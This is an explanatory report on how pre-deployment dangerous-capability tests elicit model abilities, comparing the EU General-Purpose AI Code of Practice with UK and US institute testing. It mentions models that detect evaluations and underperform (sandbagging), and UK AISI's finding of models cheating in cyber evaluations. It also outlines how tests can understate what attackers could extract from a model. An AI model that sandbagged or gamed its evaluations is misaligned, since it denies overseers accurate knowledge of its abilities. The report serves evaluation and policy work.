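# Elicitation requirements in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and in UK and US government pre-deployment testing

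## Why test scores depend on elicitation, and who sets the rules

Before an AI company releases a new model, the company and sometimes a government institute test whether the model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or planning a biological attack. The score depends on both the model and how hard the testers work to bring out its abilities. This work is called elicitation, and it consists of prompting, tools, extra computing time and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). If testers do too little of it, the score will be lower than what real users could reach, which is called under-elicitation.

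EU law requires developers of the most advanced models to run such tests, and a Code of Practice sets out the details. In the United Kingdom and the United States, government institutes run their own tests on models that companies agree to provide.

### One model, one task, three scores

Suppose the treasurer of a sports club has a year of accounts that fail to balance by £212, and asks a chatbot to find the wrong entry. Without tools, the model can only read the accounts and answer, and it will probably miss the mistake among thousands of entries. With a Python interpreter, it can write a short program that compares the accounts with the bank statements line by line. Say it now finds the wrong entry one time in ten. The treasurer can also start afresh ten times, and can easily rule out wrong answers by checking whether each correction makes the accounts balance. The model hasn't changed,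 but its chance of success has risen from near zero to 10% with the interpreter, and then to about 65% with ten attempts.

The last figure follows from a short formula. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, this gives 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. With 29 attempts, it reaches 95%. For a set of tasks, pass@k is the share the model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass rates of this kind are the main statistic the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports from its pre-release tests, according to its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

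You can't work out a model's score for ten attempts from its score for one. Two models could both average 10% on a set of tasks when given one attempt at each. If one has a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt, it will solve about 65% of them within ten attempts. The other might always solve the same tenth of the tasks and never the rest, so its score would stay at 10%.

The formula also assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how much this matters by letting models submit answers repeatedly within one run on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When models received feedback on whether each answer was right, resubmission raised the share of questions solved by 25.2 percentage points. Without that feedback the gain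 was 9.3 points, even though the scoring counted a question as solved if any submission was correct. Repeated attempts are therefore more useful to someone breaking into a computer system, who usually learns at once whether an attempt worked, than to someone following a model's laboratory instructions, who may wait weeks to find out.

Besides tools and repeated attempts, UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, lists prompts that push the model to break a task into parts, several copies of a model that criticise one another's work, and scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, feeds back the results and lets it act in steps. In the treasurer's case, it would run the Python program and show the model the output. UK AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase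 in training compute would have. It also calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says its methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

Refusals can also lower scores. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests and often add filters, so a model that can write an attack program may still score zero on a test that requires one. Testers who want to measure ability therefore ask for the fewest-safeguards version, which has the least safety training and filtering. A separate test should measure whether the public version's safeguards would stop an attacker, because combining the two makes a strong model with good refusals look weak.

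### Why a test gives only a lower bound

S(m, e) is the score of model m under set-up e. The set-up includes everything the testers choose: the prompt, tools, scaffold, number of attempts, version of the model, and budget of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. A fixed protocol sets e, the tasks and the scoring before the test begins. Other people can then repeat the test and compare S(m₁, e) with S(m₂, e), knowing that both models nominally had the same chance to perform well.

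The question about risk is different. Let E(B) be the collection of all set-ups that an attacker with budget B could try, where the budget includes time and skill as well as money. What the attacker can get out of the model is the best of these:

R(m, B) = the maximum of S(m, e) over all e in E(B)

Testers try a few of the set-ups in E(B) and keep the highest score. An untried set-up may produce a higher score, possibly a much higher one, so the test result is a lower bound on R(m, B). Under-elicitation is the gap between that result and R(m, B).

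That argument depends on two conditions. The first is that the attacker could match the testers' set-up. A government team with the fewest-safeguards version of a model, a purpose-built scaffold and software that confirms each correct answer may get more from the model than an amateur ever would, and its score would then not be a lower bound on what the amateur could do. The second is that the score reflects real ability. Luck on a small set of tasks can inflate it, and so can cheating, where a model gets credit without doing the task as intended. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers have to check both conditions before treating a score as a lower bound.

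Caps on steps, tokens or spending can make a test score understate what a model can do. They keep tests affordable and comparable, and until late 2025 they had little effect on scores, because models that hadn't solved a task early rarely solved it later. When UK AISI and the security company Irregular raised the caps on their cyber tasks, they found that this was no longer true. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by UK AISI in March 2026, estimates that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so an attacker with modest means could afford them. The finding covers only cyber tasks, and UK AISI warns that its samples were too small to determine the true success rates precisely.

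A natural response is to keep raising the budget until the score stops changing. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, lists this "practical plateau" as one way to summarise ability, alongside the more usual score at a fixed budget, and notes that the plateau has no definite value if the score never levels off. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* advises readers to treat a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound.

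A flat curve is better evidence than a rising one, but only for the dimension that the testers varied. When McFadyen and colleagues tested models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points. Letting the models submit revised answers, and counting the best one, raised the share of conversations they handled well by 14 percentage points. A tester who had varied only the token budget would have concluded that the models could do no better. McFadyen and colleagues used simple methods that others can reproduce and applied them the same way to every model, but they say that this comparability doesn't guarantee full elicitation.

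The collection E(B) also changes over time. UK AISI's reasons for retesting a model after release include new agent frameworks and newly discovered ways to bring out abilities or get around safeguards, both of which can come from people who had no part in the original test. Prices also fall, so the same B buys more tokens each year. The search for the maximum has no natural end. Testers stop when time or money runs out, or when they judge that further effort is unlikely to change the decision, and that judgement can be wrong.

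This weakness is clearest when a test finds nothing. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. A run of 520 prompts without a harmful answer multiplies the odds that the model is the dangerous one by 0.77, which is almost no evidence. For more common harms, at a rate of one in 100, a clean run of the same length is strong evidence of the lower rate. But Kaur finds that a clean run of any length provides almost no evidence about whether some form of elicitation could produce the harmful output.

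This is the case for open probing, in which experts adapt to what the model does and look for abilities or behaviour that the fixed tasks miss. Kaur gives an illustrative example of a campaign that would elicit harm from a dangerous model nine times in ten and from an acceptable one only once in ten. If one such campaign finds nothing, that is as much evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean prompts at the rates above. To measure a campaign's actual rates, testers would have to run it on models whose danger they already know, but a campaign in which experts improvise is hard to repeat. Open probing gets closer to R(m, B) than a fixed protocol does, but outsiders have trouble telling how close. Anyone can verify the fixed protocol's result, S(m, e), though it may be a poor estimate of R(m, B).

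A score should be reported with the test set-up, whichever method produced it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe the abilities of AI models, treats a claim about ability that omits elicitation details as a claim only about the configuration tested. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) says developers should publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the elicitation conditions, so that others know what went untested.

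### Who tests, and who sees the results

The EU's rule is the only one of the three with the force of law. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The statute therefore includes both the fixed and the open approach but gives no guidance on how to weigh one against the other. The systemic-risk category currently includes models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

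The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by thirteen independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, sets out the Act's duties in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act have been mandatory since 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), enforcement began in August 2026 for new models and begins in August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers dangerous abilities. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. Providers that don't sign have to show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. CSET says signatories have a "presumption of conformity", but Article 55 uses that phrase only for formal European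 standards. Until such a standard exists, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate that they comply, which is a weaker position.

Under this regime the provider tests the model, sometimes with outside evaluators, and reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The main document is the Model Report, which covers the model's risks, tests and safeguards. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to request further documents, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Officials must keep what they receive confidential. Providers have to publish only summaries. By CSET's reading, they have to do so only when a model could pose more risk than others on the EU market,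 and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce that risk.

In the UK, the government does the testing itself. UK AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, has evaluated advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers give it access voluntarily, so the terms, such as which version the testers get and for how long, are negotiable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have memoranda of understanding with the UK government that include commitments to work with AISI, and Google DeepMind and Microsoft have partnerships with the institute. The developer hears the findings and the government can use them, but the public learns only what UK AISI decides to publish. For example, UK AISI did not publish its biology findings from the 2024 test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it ran jointly with its US counterpart.

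That counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, and has changed its name twice. It was the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had taken the name in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes its mission as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.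 Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST's public news list includes only a handful of results, most of them for Chinese models that anyone could already download.

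## What the EU Code requires of an evaluation

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the duties on testing in a few short Measures and puts the detail in appendices and a glossary. CSET describes the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models. The chapter specifies fairly exactly what a test must achieve but leaves most choices of method to the provider.

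### From a risk to a test

Before anyone prompts the model, the provider must consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It may have to add others. For each risk, Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios of how the harm could come about, and the provider decides how many to write and in what detail. These scenarios later determine which attacker the testers have to match.

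Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". The provider can choose among question sets, benchmarks, practical tasks, simulations, red-teaming (attacks on the model by people playing an adversary) and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. It must also do open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", so fixed tasks alone don't satisfy the Measure.

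Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the legal basis for these requirements, requires "standardised protocols", but the Code doesn't supply any. It relies on the term "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever providers accept among themselves as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that tests its model the way its competitors do therefore meets best practice but falls short of the Code. The standard is demanding as written but hard to apply, because the chapter doesn't list the techniques at the forefront, and the UK's AI Security Institute has found that techniques often transfer poorly from one model to the next.

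Appendix 3.1 adds three qualities that every evaluation in the full risk assessment must have. The first is internal validity, which means that the result is accurate within the test. Providers can support it with large enough samples, checks that the test questions weren't in the training data, and a close reading of what the model did. The second is external validity, which means that the result is a usable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Providers can support it by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. The third is reproducibility, which conflicts with open probing more than the other two do.

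Weak elicitation can damage an evaluation's internal validity and external validity separately. If a software bug stops the model from using its tools, the score is wrong even as a measure of the model's performance on that test. If the tools work but are much poorer than an attacker's, the score may be accurate for the test but misleading about the risk.

### How hard the testers must try

Appendix 3.2 requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The techniques it lists are more computing time, higher rate limits, better scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Testers must use them to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. The glossary's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeated attempts are a poor remedy for sandbagging, since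 a model that underperforms once may do so every time. Dealing with ordinary under-elicitation therefore does not necessarily deal with sandbagging.

Samwald and colleagues set two minimum requirements for elicitation. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario. They must also match the model's expected use, for instance by giving it equivalent scaffolds and tools. Expected use includes the products that the provider plans for the model, as well as products that already use similar models, if the provider knows of them and can't rule out similar use of its own model.

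The notation from the previous section makes the floors easier to compare. Let B_a be the misuse actor's budget of money, time and skill, U the collection of set-ups in expected use, and T the collection of set-ups that the testers try. Taken together, the floors amount roughly to this:

the maximum of S(m, e) over all e in T ≥ the larger of R(m, B_a) and the maximum of S(m, e) over all e in U

A provider can measure the part about expected use, because it knows its own products and can run the model in them. It can't measure R(m, B_a), because somebody may always find a better set-up, but it can show that its testers had at least the skills, tools, money and time that the attacker would have. Appendix 3.2 is consistent with this, since it requires providers to match the actors' "model elicitation capabilities" and doesn't refer to a score.

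Above the floors, the Code gives no obvious stopping point. Read literally, "minimise" would justify more work on the scaffold for as long as the provider had staff to do it. EU law sets a limit through the principle of proportionality, under which a requirement must be suitable for its purpose, be no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and not impose burdens that clearly outweigh its benefits. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to AI testing in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. They report that no clear scientific method exists for deciding when it is proportionate to require an evaluation. They treat the choice of scaffold and the sample size as affecting both a test's burden and its value, so deciding how much elicitation to require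 is part of the same unsolved problem.

### The two floors in a cyber case

Mougan and colleagues use the example of an attacker who wants a model to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. To apply the first floor, a provider has to decide who this attacker is. It could use a profile from the Code's glossary, although the Code uses that profile to describe the outsiders a provider must prevent from stealing the model. These outsiders are roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for attacks but no access to the target.

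Suppose a provider names this team as its misuse actor. It plans to sell the model as a coding agent with access to a command line, and it knows that a security company has built a tool for testing networks on its previous model. Appendix 3.2 specifies no tools or amounts, but a reasonable reading of the two floors would produce a list like this:

| Part of the set-up | To match the attackers | To match expected use |
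|---|---|---|
| Tools and scaffold | A purpose-built scaffold with debuggers, programs that search for crashes, and a private copy of the target software | The coding agent's own tools, and equivalents of those in the security company's product |
| Skill | Security professionals who revise the prompts and scaffold after failed runs | Engineers who know how the products run the model |
| Safeguards | The fewest-safeguards version, or ways around the safeguards as good as the team could find; also fine-tuning, if the attackers could do it | The settings and system prompt that customers will get |
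| Attempts and tokens | As many as a plausible share of €1 million would buy | The highest limits on tokens, running time and parallel copies that customers will get |
| Feedback | Confirmation of whether each exploit works, which the team could get from its own copy | The error messages and test results that the products return to the model |

The row on attempts shows how far an ordinary test can fall short. UK AISI's long runs on cyber tasks, described earlier, cost about $10 each, so the attacking team could afford roughly 10,000 of them with a tenth of its money. Suppose the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A provider that tries the task ten times has a 99% chance of seeing only failures, and might well conclude that the model can't do it. The attackers would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of at least one working exploit after 1,000 runs, and would be almost certain of one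 after 10,000. The provider would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, which would cost about $30,000, a small sum for a company training a model of this class.

The calculation assumes independent attempts with a constant success rate. A real team would probably spend part of the money on a better scaffold and raise the rate, so the provider has to match more than the number of runs.

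If the provider instead names an amateur with €1,000 to spend, that attacker can afford about 100 runs and has a 9.5% chance of success with the same model on the same task. This choice changes the result from near certainty to roughly one in ten and reduces the testing the provider needs to do. Appendix 3.2 does not specify which attacker is the right one. The actor has to be "relevant to the systemic risk scenario", but the provider wrote the scenario. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law by turning systemic risk into a flexible legal category, and in this example that uncertainty has a measurable effect on the test.

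The floors can also be too low. An attacker of modest ability may be right for a scenario even though the provider's researchers know a much stronger technique. They should still use that technique, because the general duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation applies. The score may then exceed what the attacker could achieve, and the provider would have to explain the difference when it uses the score to judge the risk.

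### People, access and time

Appendix 3.4 covers the conditions under which the testers work. Teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the field in question. The chapter gives a doctorate, recognised publications, a published test method or three years of relevant work as alternative indications of this. They must also have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate:

- the fewest-safeguards version;
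- the model's chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering;
- raw outputs and internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer.

They should get the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results if the risk and the method call for them.

Samwald and colleagues give a minimum of 20 business days for testing, one of the few figures in the testing rules, and consider it suitable for most risks and test methods. The figure is an example, so providers are not bound to it exactly. The time has to cover designing or adapting the tests, fixing faults, running the tests and analysing the results. Four weeks is not long if a team also has to build a scaffold for a new model. A provider that leaves less time because of its own launch date would probably have a weak excuse, since Mougan and colleagues say that judging the burden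 of a test should take into account how far a provider's constraints are "self-inflicted".

The Code sets no figure for computing budgets. It requires them to be "adequate" for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and it requires an engineering budget that allows staff to look for bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores. These requirements are sensible because an evaluator can check each of them. For example, an evaluator can check whether the team reran the tasks that failed, and whether someone read the failed attempts to see if the model refused or a tool broke. It is much harder to judge whether the total budget is adequate.

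Appendix 3.3 also requires providers to test their safeguards, including against people who try to get around them. The more a provider relies on a safeguard in judging the risk acceptable, the more thorough the test has to be.

Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators to test the model as well. They need expertise in the risk, experience of model testing and proper information security, and must be financially independent of the provider and outside its control. They work to the same standards as the internal team and must get adequate access, time and resources. The provider may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without express permission, so that their questions aren't used in training.

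The duty does not apply when the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or when the provider has looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. A provider that relies on this second exception must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Outside testing was a disputed part of the Code. Recital 114 of the AI Act provides for "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, and industry respondents argued in submissions to the drafters that the Code should leave providers the same choice. The case for outside testing is strong for elicitation, though, because an internal team that has overlooked a technique will probably overlook it again when it reviews its own work.

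### Repeatable results without a common protocol

The Code's glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results from the same input data, code, techniques and conditions, so that other people can check the results or improve on them. Providers don't have to use standard tests or the same set-up as each other.

A provider can show reproducibility through peer review, a successful repetition by an independent party, or public interfaces and standard tools. It can also securely give the AI Office adequate test data, code, and details of the environment and its elicitation techniques. The glossary joins these examples with "and/or", so the last may be sufficient alone. A team can therefore spend weeks adapting a scaffold to one model, freeze the version that worked best and give it to the AI Office. In the earlier notation, the provider may choose almost any e, as long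 as it records e well enough for someone else to rerun S(m, e).

This removes much of the conflict between repeatable and thorough testing, but researchers outside the company may be unable to rerun a test that the AI Office can.

Open-ended testing is harder to reproduce. Appendix 3 covers all the evaluations that Measure 3.2 requires in a full assessment, so on a literal reading the improvised part must be reproducible too. An expert's search isn't reproducible, because a second expert would follow different leads, but its findings can be if the first expert saves the prompts, settings and model version. Another expert can then replay the conversation that produced a dangerous answer and count how often the answer recurs. If the search finds nothing, a second team can still read the log, but repeating the recorded steps tells them little about what other approaches might have found.

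The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, addressed this problem explicitly by letting providers depart from the usual standard of rigour for "preliminary and exploratory research" if they documented the departure. The final chapter has no such provision, but its definition of reproducibility is flexible enough that a careful log might satisfy it.

The second draft also included a fourth quality, portability. An evaluation was portable if other engineers could readily run it, so it had to depend as little as possible on any particular model. The target for larger companies was that 25% of the evaluations they used as evidence in a Model Report be fully portable. The final text omits portability, the requirement that would have most helped people compare different companies' models.

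Scores are also hard to compare over time, because a provider must keep up with the state of the art and so should test this year's model with better methods than it used last year. If one company had used the lower token limit from UK AISI's cyber estimate and another had used the higher limit a year later, each in line with the methods of the time, they could have reported scores that differed by a factor of six for equally capable models. Running the old set-up alongside the new one would separate improvements in the model from improvements in the testing, but the Code doesn't require this.

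The Code also doesn't specify how much open-ended testing is enough. A provider could hire three experts for a week or thirty for two months and describe either as open-ended testing. The second draft set a rough target for larger companies, which would aim to spend 10% of their internal research hours on exploratory safety research. Hours are a poor measure of the quality of a search, and the Code no longer includes this target. Mougan and colleagues suggest that evaluators should continue until they have enough confidence in their estimate of the risk. This is reasonable, but hard to follow when a search finds nothing, because testers seldom know how likely they were to find a danger if one existed.

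### Where a light test is enough

Fixed tests are clearly useful between full assessments. Measure 1.2 requires "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, which "need not adhere to Appendix 3". The provider sets when they take place, for example after a certain amount of training or when more users get access. An automated benchmark is suitable because it is cheap enough to run often and shows when something has changed. If the results suggest a greater risk, the provider must test more deeply or start a full assessment.

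A light test can miss a dangerous ability, but the provider must still carry out a full assessment before releasing the model, so the mistake would delay the discovery. The delay still matters if the provider's own staff are using the model in the meantime, or if the ability appears after release because someone has built a better scaffold.

Mougan and colleagues would rely more on light tests. Their cyber example compares three sets of tasks. HonestCyberEval gives the model the relevant pieces of code, in which the test's designers have planted vulnerabilities. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions and requires several connected systems. CyberGym covers more vulnerabilities, requires the model to both find and exploit them, and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and the others only if signs of higher risk emerge. The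 reasoning is that a model that clearly fails an easy version of a task is unlikely to manage the real one.

That reasoning holds if the testers make the task easier and still work hard to bring out the model's ability. HonestCyberEval is light in this sense, because it gives the model help that an attacker wouldn't have. A test can also be light because it allows few tokens, one attempt or no tools. Failure is then weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring it out. Under the Code's recitals, providers are expected to use at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk, which a short run with a poor scaffold can't do.

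The "similarly safe or safer" rule in Appendix 2.2 gives a benchmark comparison more weight. A provider may apply it to a new model, one risk at a time, if three conditions hold:

1. It foresees no materially different risk scenario from those for an earlier "safe reference model".
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from a negligible margin or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
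3. It knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reason, that would suggest a materially greater risk.

The provider must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors. In return, it doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk before release and doesn't have to give outsiders free access to the model afterwards. If the status covers every risk, the provider is also exempt from the six-monthly Model Report updates. Appendix 2.2 doesn't exempt it from running its own evaluations under Appendix 3.

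*EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the Code's third draft by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, welcomed the draft's effort to avoid duplicate work on derived models. The motive is sound, because a company that makes a cheaper version of a model shouldn't have to hire a new team of biologists to confirm that this version is less capable in biology.

But a lower score on one set-up doesn't guarantee a lower risk. Suppose the reference model solves 40% of a benchmark's tasks with a small token budget and the new model solves 39%. If the new model makes much better use of additional tokens, the reference model might solve 45% at an attacker's budget and the new model 70%. The new model would seem no more dangerous based on the small-budget scores, and the provider would be free to release it without the outside tests most likely to reveal the mistake.

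Several parts of the rule reduce this danger. The benchmarks must follow Measure 3.2, which brings in the elicitation duties of Appendix 3.2, though it is hard to see how a "light-weight" benchmark could meet them in full. A provider that knows the new model gains more from long runs can't meet the third condition. The provider must also still do its own full evaluations, so the error goes undetected only if those miss it too. But the same people may run both the benchmarks and the full evaluations, with the same scaffold and the same beliefs about what the model can do. Any difference that remains unknown because of under-elicitation doesn't count against the status.

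The choice of reference model is another weak point. Any model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can qualify without having gone through the Code's full assessment, if the provider has sufficient insight into it and no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, and the new model can stay on the market during that time without any outside evaluation.

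These problems probably affect mostly smaller models and modest updates, the main beneficiaries of the rule, because a flagship that clearly beats its predecessor on the benchmarks doesn't qualify. As an inexpensive precaution, providers of those models could run the comparison at two or three token budgets and see whether the gap between the models changes. If the new model catches up as the budget grows, the provider has grounds to doubt that the second and third conditions are met.

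### How the numbers left the text

The final wording on elicitation is much looser than an earlier draft's. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* counted elicitation as state of the art when it matched the best-known combination of techniques for the model or comparable ones, including techniques the provider used internally and those that others had documented. For the most severe risks, a provider would roughly match the elicitation effort in its leading non-safety research projects. Proposed indicators set this effort at an average of 75% of the engineering hours on the provider's largest internal non-safety project for the highest risk tiers, and 33% for lower tiers.

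Industry respondents objected that percentages of engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage companies from automating the work. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) dropped numerical indicators from the whole Code, and its chairs told readers not to expect them in the final version. Under the heading "Future-Proof", the chairs explained in general terms that they used flexible wording because AI changes quickly and the Code had to balance specific commitments against the ability to update them. They also wanted to avoid unnecessary proxy measures, which companies can satisfy without achieving their purpose.

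Engineering hours are one such proxy. A company could meet a quota of hours with unproductive work, while one that used AI agents to build better scaffolds in a tenth of the time would appear to have made less effort. AI now does much of the programming at the leading companies, so a target set in human hours would already be out of date.

Removing the definition of state-of-the-art elicitation is harder to defend on those grounds, because it contained no number and "best-known" would cover new techniques as people discovered them. Under that definition, an outsider could also ask a provider why it hadn't used a published method that had raised a comparable model's score. The final definition, which refers to the "forefront" of research, allows the same question but gives the provider more room to dispute its premise. The final Code retains the second draft's duty to match misuse actors and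 its provisions on long runs, repeats and the search for bugs and refusals.

The third draft's principles included the aim that providers should have "a clear understanding of how to meet Measures". The *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that the final Code gives too little operational guidance on how to turn its high-level requirements into effective risk management. This criticism is about safety frameworks as a whole, including their risk tiers and thresholds, but elicitation is a clear example. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to be as capable as the attackers, but does not specify which attackers, how many attempts or how long a search.

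Some of this could come from outside the Code. The third draft presented the Code as a possible bridge to a formal European standard, and said the Code could refer providers to sources that change over time, such as guidance from the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. A dated list of elicitation techniques, with a few standard attacker profiles and budgets for each risk, would answer the most practical of the critics' questions, and the taskforce could revise it without amending the Code.

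## How the US and UK institutes ran their joint tests in 2024

The fullest published account of how testers work day to day comes from two tests that US AISI and UK AISI ran together in late 2024. The first was on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and the second was on OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both models failed most cyber tasks at the level of a junior professional, and by 2025 AISI had tested a model that could complete expert-level ones. The scores are therefore out of date, but the procedure is still useful to anyone planning a test.

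In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to make their testing compatible, according to AISI. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that US AISI reached its own agreements for early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in August. In the joint tests, each institute ran its own experiments, and the two compared methods and findings. They gave the developer their initial findings before the model's release. They published the Sonnet results four weeks after that model's release and the o1 results about two weeks after o1's.

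### Trial runs, repairs and the full run

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, says that staff design and review their experiments, and even draft the report, before they have access to the model. The institute compares this to preregistration in science. Staff settle the tasks, the scoring and the rules for elicitation at this stage. They choose the final prompts, tool set-up and model settings (e in the earlier notation) once they have access, because they can find out what works only by trying it on the model.

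According to the US AISI and UK AISI technical report on Sonnet, staff next ran early versions of the tests on a development set, a group of practice tasks separate from the scored ones. They checked the results by hand for faults that might be hiding the model's ability, and changed the prompts and test environments to remove them. They then ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results, and corrected a small number of further faults in the scored tasks.

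The practice tasks guard against inflated scores. If staff adjust a prompt until the model solves certain tasks, and then score the model on those same tasks, part of the score comes from the adjustments.

In its biology tests, for example, US AISI gave the model a Python interpreter with software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, made several trial runs and read the logs. Staff found common errors that had little to do with biology, such as mishandled special characters in the model's commands, and adjusted the tools accordingly. Without the logs, they could have mistaken these errors for a lack of biological knowledge.

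UK AISI found some faults in its cyber tests only after the full run. Recent changes to the institute's infrastructure had made the Python tool time out, and staff had stored the name of the target machine in a system setting instead of stating it in the prompt. Correcting both faults raised the model's performance, which UK AISI took as a sign that further gains might be possible. In a few other cases, the model had found the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. Staff counted those answers as correct.

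Corrections at this stage can bias the results, since testers tend to look harder for faults behind failures than behind successes. The risk was probably small here, because a tool that times out is plainly broken and a correct answer in the wrong format is still correct. Rewriting a prompt to help with a particular scored task would have been harder to defend.

UK AISI did not run some tasks in its software tests the intended number of times, and some runs were labelled "incomplete" with no indication of whether the model or the equipment had failed. The institute believes it dealt with most of these cases but warns that the rest may bias the scores.

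The o1 test needed more repairs. The early version that OpenAI supplied had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that some faults remained after the full run. Staff then used the development set to make those faults less frequent and ran the full set again. This was sounder than correcting the scored tasks directly, because the repairs were developed on separate tasks and the second run was a fresh measurement. However, it required running the whole suite twice within a limited period of access.

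The amount of tailoring differed between the models. The institutes had optimised their agents particularly for Sonnet and its predecessor. They considered this a conservative way to check whether the new model was more dangerous than others already on sale, but said it could create arbitrary differences in the comparison. For its software tests of o1, UK AISI checked the set-up on Sonnet and OpenAI's older GPT-4o, fixed the errors that stopped tasks from working, and made no further changes to improve performance, so o1's score on those tests is weaker evidence of its best performance.

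### How the agent worked

Most of the tests ran the model as an agent, inside a scaffold that repeated three steps:

1. The scaffold sent the model a prompt with the task, a description of the available tools and a record of everything the agent had done so far.
2. The model replied with a proposed action, usually after some written reasoning.
3. The scaffold turned the action into a command, ran it in an isolated computing environment and added the output to the record.

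On a website task, for example, the model's first reply might request a page download, and its second might specify what to do with the contents. The loop continued until the model finished the task or used up its allowance.

The agent could use a command line, a Python interpreter and commands for creating and editing files. In the cyber tests it worked in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security software, and also had Ghidra, a program for converting compiled software into readable code. The agent used a separate tool to submit its answer. On most tasks submitting ended the attempt, but where a real user could easily tell whether an answer was right, the agent could keep trying until it succeeded or ran out of time.

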